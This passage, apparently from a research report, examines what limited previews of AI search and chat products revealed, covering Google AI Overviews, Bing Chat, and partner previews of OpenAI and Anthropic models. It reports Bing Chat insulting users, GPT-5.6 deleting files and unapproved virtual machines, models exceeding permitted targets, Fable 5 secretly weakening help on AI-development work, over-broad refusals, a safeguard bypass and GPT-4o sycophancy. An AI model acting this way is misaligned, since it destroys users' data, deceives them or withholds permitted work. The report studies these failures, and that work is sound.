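Self-selection may well have affected what Google learned about satisfaction and ordinary use, but nobody outside the company can measure by how much without error rates or satisfaction scores for both Labs volunteers and the public on the same version of the product. The case is better evidence that a preview can find a type of fault without revealing how much trouble it will cause. Google had learned in 2023 that false premises confused the model, but it apparently did not foresee how many people would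 include them in searches on purpose.

### Satisfaction: Google's claims and a randomized trial

At launch, Google said that people with AI Overviews were more satisfied with their search results. Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, an internal document that became an exhibit in the US antitrust case against the company, added that people who use overviews "actually use Search more". Google repeated both claims almost word for word in its 2025 guide.

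Neither document describes a comparison group. People who search a lot come across more overviews, so users of the feature would search more than other people even if it had no effect. According to a note in the internal document, most of its content was adapted from Google's explainer for SGE and earlier statements to the press, so it is unclear whether the satisfaction claim rests on data from the public or from the volunteers in Labs.

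A randomized experiment avoids the first problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, asked participants to install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for a control group. For a second group, it removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent a third group to AI Mode whenever they searched.

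| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden | Sent to AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 396 | 374 | 295 |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches without such a click | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Ratings of satisfaction, information quality and ease, out of 5 | 4.0–4.1 | 4.0–4.1 | 2.9–3.2 |

On searches that would have triggered an overview, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times when the overview appeared and 0.61 times when the extension hid it, a 38% reduction that Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. On other searches, where both groups saw the same kind of page, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. Hiding overviews did not measurably change how often people searched, which conflicts with the idea that overviews make people use Google more.

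It did not change their satisfaction either. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change to Google or were unsure. This is evidence against a large improvement in satisfaction, but the survey might have missed a small one because it asked about Google as a whole after two weeks, and only about 42% of searches triggered an overview. Google may measure satisfaction search by search, which could pick up benefits that people had forgotten by the time they answered a survey.

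### The experiment's own volunteers

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. In the previous 20 days, they had to have visited Google at least ten times, visited at least 25 different websites, and browsed on at least ten days. They had to let the extension monitor them, and they earned a bonus if they kept it installed for two weeks.

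Random assignment did not make the participants typical, just as a lottery among waitlist applicants would not. Control group members who stayed the full two weeks made about 98 searches each, or seven a day. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied 900 US adults from a panel that Ipsos had recruited by sampling addresses. These adults visited Google's search pages 91,121 times in March 2025, or about 3.3 times a day each. The two studies counted searches slightly differently, but the people in the experiment probably searched about twice as often.

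Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment also encountered overviews more often than the Ipsos panel did, at a rate of 42% compared with 18%. Google may have shown overviews more often by January 2026 than it had ten months earlier, but the difference could also reflect what each group searched for. In the panel data, longer searches and searches phrased as questions were more likely to produce an overview.

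In the experiment, hiding an overview added about 0.28 clicks per search among participants who were more comfortable with AI tools, compared with about 0.15 among those who were less comfortable. A preview that attracts people who like AI would therefore exaggerate how much overviews reduce visits to other websites. The effect was also larger among people over 37 (about 0.32 clicks) than among younger ones (0.18), so a preview with too many young people would understate it. If Labs attracted young people who were comfortable with AI, the two errors could have partly canceled out.

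Data from the actual rollout suggest a smaller effect on traffic than Agarwal and Sen found in their experiment. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Overviews had become the default in the US, but not in the European countries where most readers of the other two editions live. After the launch, traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that the difference between the two results could be partly due to the experiment's active, knowledgeable volunteers, to Wikipedia itself, and to how often people saw overviews.

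Much of the gap probably exists because many searches showed no overview and many Wikipedia readers were outside the US. The 38% reduction applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches in the experiment, overviews reduced clicks by about 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, so if the entire 5% fall came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by roughly 12% to 14%. This is a rough upper estimate because readers in some other countries also began to see overviews later in 2024. Even so, it leaves a much smaller difference to attribute to the volunteers' unusual habits.

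### Accuracy two years after launch

Google's fixes in 2024 focused on strange questions and unreliable sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested a more ordinary kind of accuracy, whether the overviews matched the web pages they cited. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from 19 categories through Google. They then split the overviews that appeared into 98,020 claims and checked each one.

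The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% conflicted with the pages, and the other 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim can still be true, but people who check the sources will fairly often fail to find what the overview told them. Google guarantees that overviews show only information that high-quality web results support.

Better sources alone would not solve this problem. The cited websites were on average more credible than the others on the first page of results, but a source's credibility had little relationship with whether the overview represented it accurately. Removing satire and forum jokes can prevent another answer like the one about eating rocks, but the model would be just as likely to misstate a good article.

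The results depend heavily on which searches the researchers chose. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of all searches in the sample but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Trending searches are popular, so the sample probably contains few of the obscure questions that caused trouble in 2024. The researchers also ran every search from one location in Virginia, using a fresh browser with no history. Their findings therefore cannot show how accurate overviews are for the average person, and are even less informative about how the feature responds to someone trying to break it.

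### How AI Mode left Labs

Google introduced AI Mode in March 2025 with a less intrusive design than AI Overviews. It did not appear automatically on the results page, so people in the trial had to choose its tab or visit its web address. Google's guide describes the feature as a response to power users who wanted AI answers for more of their searches.

The company also applied some lessons from 2024. It extended the satire protections it had developed for AI Overviews to AI Mode, which generally returned ordinary web results when Google lacked confidence in an AI answer. According to the guide, unusual searches could still produce odd responses. But Google intended AI Mode to answer far more questions than AI Overviews did, so AI Mode had more opportunities to make mistakes.

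Google moved much faster with AI Mode than it had with AI Overviews. AI Mode spent eleven weeks in Labs, while SGE had spent nearly a year there. Google then tested AI Mode on people outside Labs for less than three weeks, compared with more than seven for overviews. The shorter tests left less time to discover rare problems, but a mistake in AI Mode would also reach fewer people who had never asked for AI answers.

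Keeping AI Mode separate also made the Labs feedback more relevant. In January 2026, an ordinary search still led to the standard results page, so Agarwal and Sen had to redirect their participants' searches to AI Mode. People who used AI Mode after its general release had therefore usually chosen to, as the Labs volunteers had. A tab is a much weaker filter than a waitlist, but most people who don't want the product still won't open it.

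Agarwal and Sen's third group gives some idea of what would happen without that filter. Many more people left this group than left the other two, and some installed other extensions to escape AI Mode. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups. Being moved to a new interface for every search is more disruptive than a normal launch, and people might have got used to it if they had had more than two weeks. But the ratings probably leave out many of the people who disliked AI Mode most.

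## Case report: Bing Chat's limited preview

Microsoft's trouble with Bing Chat, the chatbot in its Bing search engine, began during the preview, whereas Google's trouble with AI Overviews began after that feature had left preview. Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which Bing Chat insulted them or declared love. They had found a serious fault, but by using the product in a way that few later users would.

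### Ten days without a limit

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that everyone could try a few queries, but full access was for people who signed up. In its *Experience Guide* (2023), Microsoft asked testers to submit a personal Microsoft account for approval and install the developer version of its Edge browser, and encouraged them to report bugs. People who install an unfinished browser to try a search engine are unlikely to be typical search users.

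Natasha Crampton, who oversees responsible AI at Microsoft, described the first testers as a small group of early users. By February 22, more than a million people in 169 countries had come off the waitlist, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up.

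The alarming transcripts appeared at about the same time. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that the chatbot's replies to Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, called him ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a conversation in which the chatbot used the name Sydney, professed love for him and claimed that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, he got sensible advice, followed by more declarations of love. Enthusiasts collected similar exchanges on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*.

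The launch itself may have triggered some of the hostile replies. In the exchange with O'Brien, Bing Chat's replies became hostile with complaints about news coverage of its errors. The chatbot could find such articles through web search, and hardly any existed before the public could try it.

### How long conversations went wrong

Microsoft blamed long conversations. It found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". The company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

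Both are plausible given how the chatbot worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the system sent the language model each new message along with the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results. At the start of a session there was almost no conversation to send. By the fifteenth question, the conversation probably made up much of the input, including any odd replies the model had already produced, so a hostile exchange could lead to more hostile replies.

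Microsoft told testers that reaching this point took a lot of prompting, so "most of you won't run into it". It later reported that the vast majority of testers found what they wanted within five turns (a turn is one question and one reply), and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It didn't publish the share of conversations that reached 15 questions, where it had seen the trouble. That share must be at least about 1%, because a conversation with 50 messages contains more than 15 questions whether or not replies count as messages.

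Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, described the bad cases as "literally a handful" among a million testers. But he could only count cases that somebody had reported or published. If testers held a million conversations before Microsoft limited their length, and 1% were very long, there would have been 10,000 very long conversations. Most were probably harmless, but nobody outside the company can tell how many were not.

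### Why Microsoft's own tests missed it

Microsoft had tested the system for months, starting in late summer 2022 with red-teaming of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot. It later ran many rounds of similar tests on Bing's new features. It also simulated conversations. Experts wrote templates for exchanges that could lead to harmful content, an AI system played the user by following them, and GPT-4 labeled the results. This method can produce many conversations, but only of the kinds the experts thought of.

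The new measures covered jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), harmful content, and claims that the chatbot's sources did not support. A declaration of love does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Microsoft researchers later recalled that they had to expand their framework for measuring harm to handle open-ended text and evolving conversations.

Microsoft acknowledged in a statement that "long and intricate" sessions were not something it would typically find in internal testing, and said it had opened the preview precisely to find "atypical use cases". Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again*, which quoted the statement, called the claim about internal testing disingenuous. Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that veered into personal territory. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology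 officer, argued that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", Fortune reported.

"Impossible" is too strong a word for finding this behavior before release, since a company can pay people to talk to a chatbot for an afternoon. According to SupplyChainBrain's summary of New York Times reporting, AI researchers already knew that open-ended, personal conversations could draw unsettling replies from chatbots. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that a company can't anticipate every interaction without falling behind its competitors, but still considered the release irresponsible at that scale.

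Microsoft's testers probably tested the chatbot as a search tool. Within a week, volunteers were using it for what the company called "social entertainment", a use it "didn't fully envision".

### Earlier complaints from India

Microsoft had tested the chatbot publicly before the February preview. The company confirmed that it began testing a chat feature named Sydney, built on earlier models, in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023) cites a report by The Verge that public tests began in 2021 in a small number of countries. Digital Trends relayed a claim that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in Indonesia sometime between November 2022 and January 2023.

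On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about the chatbot's replies, which included "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those Roose and others received three months later. The forum has since closed, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy of the thread. *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (The Star, 2023) reports that when the user asked how to give feedback, the chatbot replied that it did not learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior".

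Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that the customer service representative on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, later claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

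These reports document complaints from India but none from Indonesia. They are a few forum posts about an older version, so they can't show how often the fault occurred. They do weaken the idea that only American journalists and enthusiasts trying to provoke the chatbot could bring it out. They also show that the small test failed even though some users noticed the problem and described it, because their descriptions did not reach anyone able to act on them. In February, the people who met the problem had newspaper columns and large online followings.

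### How 71% could approve

The 71% rating and the transcripts are compatible, partly because they probably describe different features. Microsoft applied the figure to "AI-powered answers" in its first-week review, and to "search and answers capabilities" a week later. The hostile replies came from the chat feature. Microsoft's wording was unclear enough that Kniskern (2023), in *Microsoft plans changes based on feedback for Bing Chat*, attributed the score to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons inside the chat.

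Even if the rating did include chat, a rare failure would barely change it. Suppose testers rate 1,000 conversations, ten of which turn hostile and get a thumbs-down. If testers like 71.7% of the other 990, the overall score is 71%. Removing every hostile conversation would raise it by less than one point, a change that would be easy to miss in a weekly report. A thumbs-down for a disturbing conversation lowers the average no more than one for a slow page or an out-of-date sports score.

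Users might not give a hostile conversation a thumbs-down. Someone who spends two hours trying to make a chatbot behave strangely may be delighted when it does, so enthusiasts can raise a satisfaction score while finding the product's worst faults.

Microsoft did not publish how many people gave ratings, what share of testers they were, or a score for ordinary Bing results to compare with the 71%. It is also unclear whether the figure is a share of people or of ratings. A company would most want to use such a score to predict how much the public will like the product, but this one came from people who had joined a waitlist and then chosen to give a rating.

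### The right people to find a fault

A preview full of heavy users helps find a fault but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. As an invented example, suppose 10% of enthusiasts hold a very long conversation in their first week, compared with 0.5% of other people, and 1% of these conversations turn hostile. Enthusiasts make up 10% of the target population but 80% of the preview.

| | 1,000 people chosen at random | 1,000 preview testers |
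|---|---|---|
| Hold a long conversation | 1.45% | 8.1% |
| Chance that at least one gets hostile replies | 13% | 56% |

The preview is about four times as likely to reveal the problem, but a company that projected the preview's rate onto everyone would expect five to six times too many hostile conversations. Both results come from the same skew, so correcting it to improve the forecast would make the problem harder to find.

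A million testers were enough to reveal the hostile behavior even without the skew toward enthusiasts. At the rates in the example, a million randomly chosen users would produce about 145 hostile conversations. Enthusiasts probably found the behavior faster, and they were far more likely to save and publish the transcripts. Publication made hostility look even more common, because readers saw the strangest conversations and none of the ordinary ones. Microsoft never released the rate of hostile sessions among testers or later users, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

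### Caps and the open preview

On February 17, Microsoft limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, they had to start a new topic, which cleared the conversation from the model's input. The cap addressed the cause Microsoft had identified, but it also prevented the long conversations that had exposed the fault.

Silicon Republic reported that many testers asked for longer chats, and that four days later Microsoft raised the limits slightly. This feedback may also have been skewed. By Microsoft's figures, the vast majority of testers did not need more than five turns, but those who did had a strong reason to write in.

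Microsoft kept raising Bing Chat's limits. When the cap reached eight turns per session, gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* presented the increase as a sign that Microsoft's new tagging system was working. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* report later increases.

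| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | No limit | No limit | People admitted from the waitlist |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | People admitted from the waitlist |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | People admitted from the waitlist |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | People admitted from the waitlist |
| March 31 | 20 | 200 | People admitted from the waitlist |
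| May 4 | Apparently still 20 | Apparently still 200 | Anyone with a Microsoft account |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Anyone with a Microsoft account |

On May 4, Microsoft dropped the waitlist and moved to what it called an open preview. By its count, people had held over half a billion chats in 90 days. Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge* had put the total at about 45 million after the first month, which included the ten days without a cap. If both posts counted chats the same way, more than 90% of the chats in the limited preview took place under a cap.

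The caps probably changed little about short, ordinary use. In that first month, testers averaged about three chats per session. In September 2023, when the limit had reached 30 per conversation, Parakhin wrote that "nobody hits 30", according to Search Engine Roundtable. A company could reasonably use the capped preview to predict how many people would ask a quick question and leave.

The first-month average is less informative about heavy use because Microsoft had capped sessions for most of that month. Under a five-turn cap, someone with 50 questions appears in the records as ten short sessions instead of one very long one, even though their habits haven't changed.

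The caps on conversation length prevent a comparison of hostile replies in long conversations between the early preview and later mass use. By May the limit was high enough for conversations to pass 15 questions again, but Microsoft had also been changing the product daily. If hostile replies became rarer after the waitlist ended, the caps, the product changes and the arrival of more typical users could each explain it. The 2024 Copilot records cannot be used to separate these causes either, because they start more than ten months after the only period without a cap.

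## Case reports: partner firms and invited testers, 2025–2026

Microsoft admitted more than a million people to Bing's preview before it dropped the waitlist. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of their most capable models first to organizations they had chosen, in one case reportedly about 20. Both companies also let selected customers and reviewers try models before launch. Such testers can be very good at judging a model for their own work but still poor at predicting how the public will react.

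### Why chosen partners differ from the public

A partner firm has skilled staff test the model. The payments company Stripe tried Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic relayed Stripe's report that the model had migrated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Engineers have to specify such a job and check the result. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a medical bill often can't check the answer, so a mistake is more likely to go unnoticed.

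Partners also tend to bring prepared tasks. The trading firm IMC tested Fable 5 on its own trading analysis evaluations and reported excellent results on almost all of them. A fixed set of tasks is useful for comparing models, but it contains only the problems the firm thought to include. People using a chatbot at home type vague requests, change their minds halfway through and give up without explaining why.

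Partners usually agree to keep an unreleased product confidential, and they have a contact at the developer when it goes wrong. Unlike the user in India whose complaint about Bing's chatbot got no further than a support forum, a partner would probably have reached an engineer. That contact helps the developer fix faults, but because of the confidentiality, outsiders hear mainly what both sides are willing to publish.

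Many partners have a stake in the relationship. Amazon, for example, belongs to Anthropic's partner program and also sells access to Claude through its cloud business. A firm that wants early access to the next model has a reason to keep its criticism polite and private. The firms that agree to take part may also be those for which the product works best, the site selection bias that Allcott measured among electricity utilities.

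Finally, partners have little reason to abuse the product, since the developer knows who they are and can cut them off. Security firms and paid testers do attack models, but their job is to report what they find, whereas someone planning a fraud will keep a successful trick secret.

### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it intended to retire GPT-4o, whose flattering update it had withdrawn that spring. Users objected to losing the older model and complained that the new one felt cold. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Softens GPT-5 After Backlash, Restores GPT-4o, and Accelerates Shift to GPT-6*, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

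Early testers could judge whether GPT-5 did their work better, but they could not report how it felt to lose a familiar model overnight. OpenAI had not yet withdrawn GPT-4o, so anyone who missed its manner could return to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had mishandled the rollout and had learned from upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in a single day.

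A company could study this reaction by taking the old model away from a few thousand of its regular users for two weeks. It would have to choose them without asking for volunteers, because people attached to the old model would be the least likely to sign up.

The protest did not show that GPT-4o was the better product. OpenAI removed the model in February 2026, when it was at the center of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) notes that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Some of the warmth that people missed may have been the sycophancy that made the model risky.

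### GPT-5.6 Sol and government-requested access

In June 2026, an executive order called on certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for US government review before release. That month, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the most capable of which is Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company began the preview on June 26 with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and told officials who was taking part. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Citing Bloomberg, The Stack reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud.

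A group that officials vet for security reasons is a weak basis for forecasting ordinary use. If each participant needs approval, a company cannot make the group more representative by adding a few thousand subscribers. OpenAI opposed making this approval arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders.

The partners used GPT-5.6 through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and through its API, which lets firms build the model into their own software. OpenAI wanted to know whether its new safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still work reliably. Partners are well suited to answering the second question, since a firm with a deadline will notice when the system refuses or delays a harmless request.

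OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9, after 13 days. Around the same time, it launched ChatGPT Work, a product for handing whole projects to the AI system. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes the complaints that followed. Users exhausted their allowances quickly, struggled to find chats and projects in the redesigned desktop app, and got worse results from some workflows that combined several agents. OpenAI also said its launch messages focused so heavily on ChatGPT Work that Codex users got the impression the company would eventually shut down their tool.

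The partner preview could not have revealed most of this because it did not include the ChatGPT app. Firms that use the API also pay for each token (a short piece of text) the model processes, so they have no weekly subscription allowance to run out of.

Altman had claimed that GPT-5.6 was up to 54% more token-efficient than GPT-5.5 at coding with agents, while some subscribers found that its highest reasoning setting drained their allowances much faster. Both claims could be true. If the highest setting would otherwise use four times as many tokens as a subscriber's previous setting, a 54% efficiency gain would still leave it using about 2.6 times as much of the allowance. OpenAI admitted that it had made the most expensive settings too easy to select without showing their effect on limits. It reset users' limits twice in one day and changed the default settings.

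### Reports of deleted files

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three developers who said that GPT-5.6 had destroyed files or live data. One said the damage began after the model had finished the requested task.

OpenAI investigated "a handful" of reports. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computer without sandboxing, which restricts what the program can reach. The model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake.

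OpenAI had already disclosed in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for the partner preview that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low in the card for the general release. The Decoder recounts one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The model could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking, possibly losing unsaved work.

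The company therefore knew about this kind of fault and released the model anyway. It does not seem to have known about the home-folder mistake, and one employee wrote that he had "never seen anything like this occur".

Partners may have missed the mistake because of how they set up their computers. As an invented example, suppose the model deletes a home folder once in 10,000 sessions without sandboxing, and never with it. Suppose also that security rules at partner firms keep unsandboxed sessions to 2% of the total, while individual developers run 20% of theirs without sandboxing.

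| | Partner firms | Individual developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in a preview | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Unprotected sessions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deletions | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing at least one | About 10% | About 63% |

If individual developers ran a million sessions a day, the same fault would delete about 20 home folders daily. A company could raise its chance of finding the fault early by telling some testers to work without protection on computers that hold nothing valuable.

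Nobody has published the actual rate of these deletions. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to users affected globally, while OpenAI called the problem extremely rare. According to The Decoder, OpenAI still said the deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode, and began adding safeguards and steering developers toward safer settings.

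### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 went to partners who already had Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

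Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests that could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying the model, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Glasswing's partners had been working without the new safeguards, doing the kind of security work that these classifiers block. Their two months of experience could therefore show what the model was capable of, but gave little evidence of how often Fable 5 would refuse an ordinary programmer.

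Anthropic expected those refusals to annoy people and accepted that. It announced at launch that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A 5% average could mean that every user loses Fable 5 in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 loses it every time. Biologists were closer to the second case, because Anthropic had chosen to redirect most biology and chemistry requests. Many users soon complained that the safeguards were too broad.

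Another restriction caused a backlash that Anthropic apparently had not expected. Fable 5 deliberately gave less effective help with some work on developing advanced language models, and did not tell the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologized and made the restriction visible. In an explanation quoted by Willison, it said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which would therefore have taken longer to make robust. The small share of traffic affected did not indicate how many people would object to the secrecy.

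Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

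A partner's staff had found the fault that led to the suspension. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It had also warned at launch that narrow ways around the safeguards probably existed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards before release, by its own staff, outside organizations, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government. Nobody had found a "universal" method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, and none was known by June 30. The tests had predicted the model's resistance fairly well by Anthropic's account, but they did not predict how the government would respond to a narrow bypass.

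The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the model's debugging score from BridgeMind, an outside group, fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the return. BridgeMind blamed the new safeguards for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. No one has independently verified the scores, but if they are even roughly right, early customers in June were praising a noticeably different product from the one on sale in July.

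Partner access also did little to help Anthropic plan capacity. At launch the company called demand for Fable 5 "difficult to predict" and included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for extra usage. For the first week after the model returned in July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches subscribers late

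OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, to customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity program. Subscribers on its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI had rated Astra's ability to find and exploit security flaws "critical", the highest level in its risk framework, and restricted those abilities to trusted defenders, so their reports about security work would not apply to the version other customers received.

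The Free Press Journal reported that Pro subscribers, who pay the most and were used to getting new models on launch day, complained under OpenAI employees' posts when they couldn't find GPT-6 Astra. Altman apologized the next day for a "messy" rollout, and subscribers got access days later. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI reset their usage limits once for each day they had waited, and that the launch offered no option to keep data within the European Union.

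These complaints came from people who had not used Astra, so they are not evidence about whether the first users had judged it accurately. OpenAI's mistake was giving subscribers the wrong expectations about a release it had chosen to stage, when it could have announced a date for them in advance.

OpenAI's own tests checked one earlier problem more directly. After a summer incident in which its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model hard or impossible tasks and records whether it goes beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the system card, it also described Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. OpenAI could run such tests on as many tasks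 as it liked, without waiting for a partner to encounter a rare failure by chance.

### What the complaints were about

The table separates problems of access, such as price, waiting and confusion, from the behavior of a model or its safeguards.

| Complaint | Type | Could early testers have met it? | What the company knew before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of GPT-4o | Access | No, since they still had the old model | It planned the removal but misjudged the reaction |
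| GPT-5.6 allowances running out | Access | Unlikely, since API customers pay by use | It had set the limits but did not make them clear |
| GPT-5.6 deleting files | Model behavior | Yes, but rarely | It knew the general tendency, apparently not this mistake |
| Fable 5 refusing harmless requests | Safeguards | Fable 5's early customers could, but Glasswing's partners mostly could not | It knew and accepted the cost |
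| Suspension of Fable 5 | Access | No, although Amazon's researchers found the cause | It expected narrow bypasses but not the order |
| Waiting for GPT-6 Astra | Access | No, since they already had it | It had chosen to stage the release |

Companies could have avoided much of the trouble over access by changing their menus, limits or announcements without changing the model. The file deletions were the only clear failure of a model's behavior, and OpenAI had published a warning about the tendency that led to them. These releases are therefore weak evidence that partners misjudge models, and better evidence that partners test them without the subscription limits, default settings and redesigned apps that other people get.

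### GPT-6.2's critical testers

Invited testers do not always lean toward praise, so companies cannot reliably correct for tester bias by lowering their forecasts. Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, reported that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing responses, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

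Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reported OpenAI's claim that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of complex professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A model can do better on such a test and still be frustrating to use, because the score may not reflect how confusing its replies are or how much supervision it needs.

Reviewers, whose readers expect an honest verdict, may be freer to criticize a model than corporate partners, who build services on it and have a relationship with the developer to protect. Developers also choose which comments to publish in their launch posts. If 20 firms test a model and half dislike it, the developer can still publish ten favorable quotations. Anthropic described the customer comments in its Fable 5 post as "a selection". Some of the optimism that outsiders associate with early testers may therefore come from the developer's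 choice of quotations.

OpenAI accepted that the experience needed improvement, but believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute changes to the models. If so, those reviewers judged an earlier version and were too harsh on the released one. Developers have an obvious reason to explain bad reviews this way, and they rarely apply the same explanation to good ones, though early praise can also describe a version that has since changed.

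Ordinary users' reactions are inconclusive. The public comments that Mint collected mocked the announcement's presentation, asked about European certification or expressed cautious interest, and one person had yet to try the model. After launch, OpenAI found that it had been undercounting people's usage against their allowances. Swain reported in *OpenAI’s GPT‑6.2 correction means you get less AI for the same fee* that subscribers would reach their limits up to 40% faster after the correction. Even the first paying users had therefore tried the models on unusually generous terms, which would have made any early survey about value for money too favorable.

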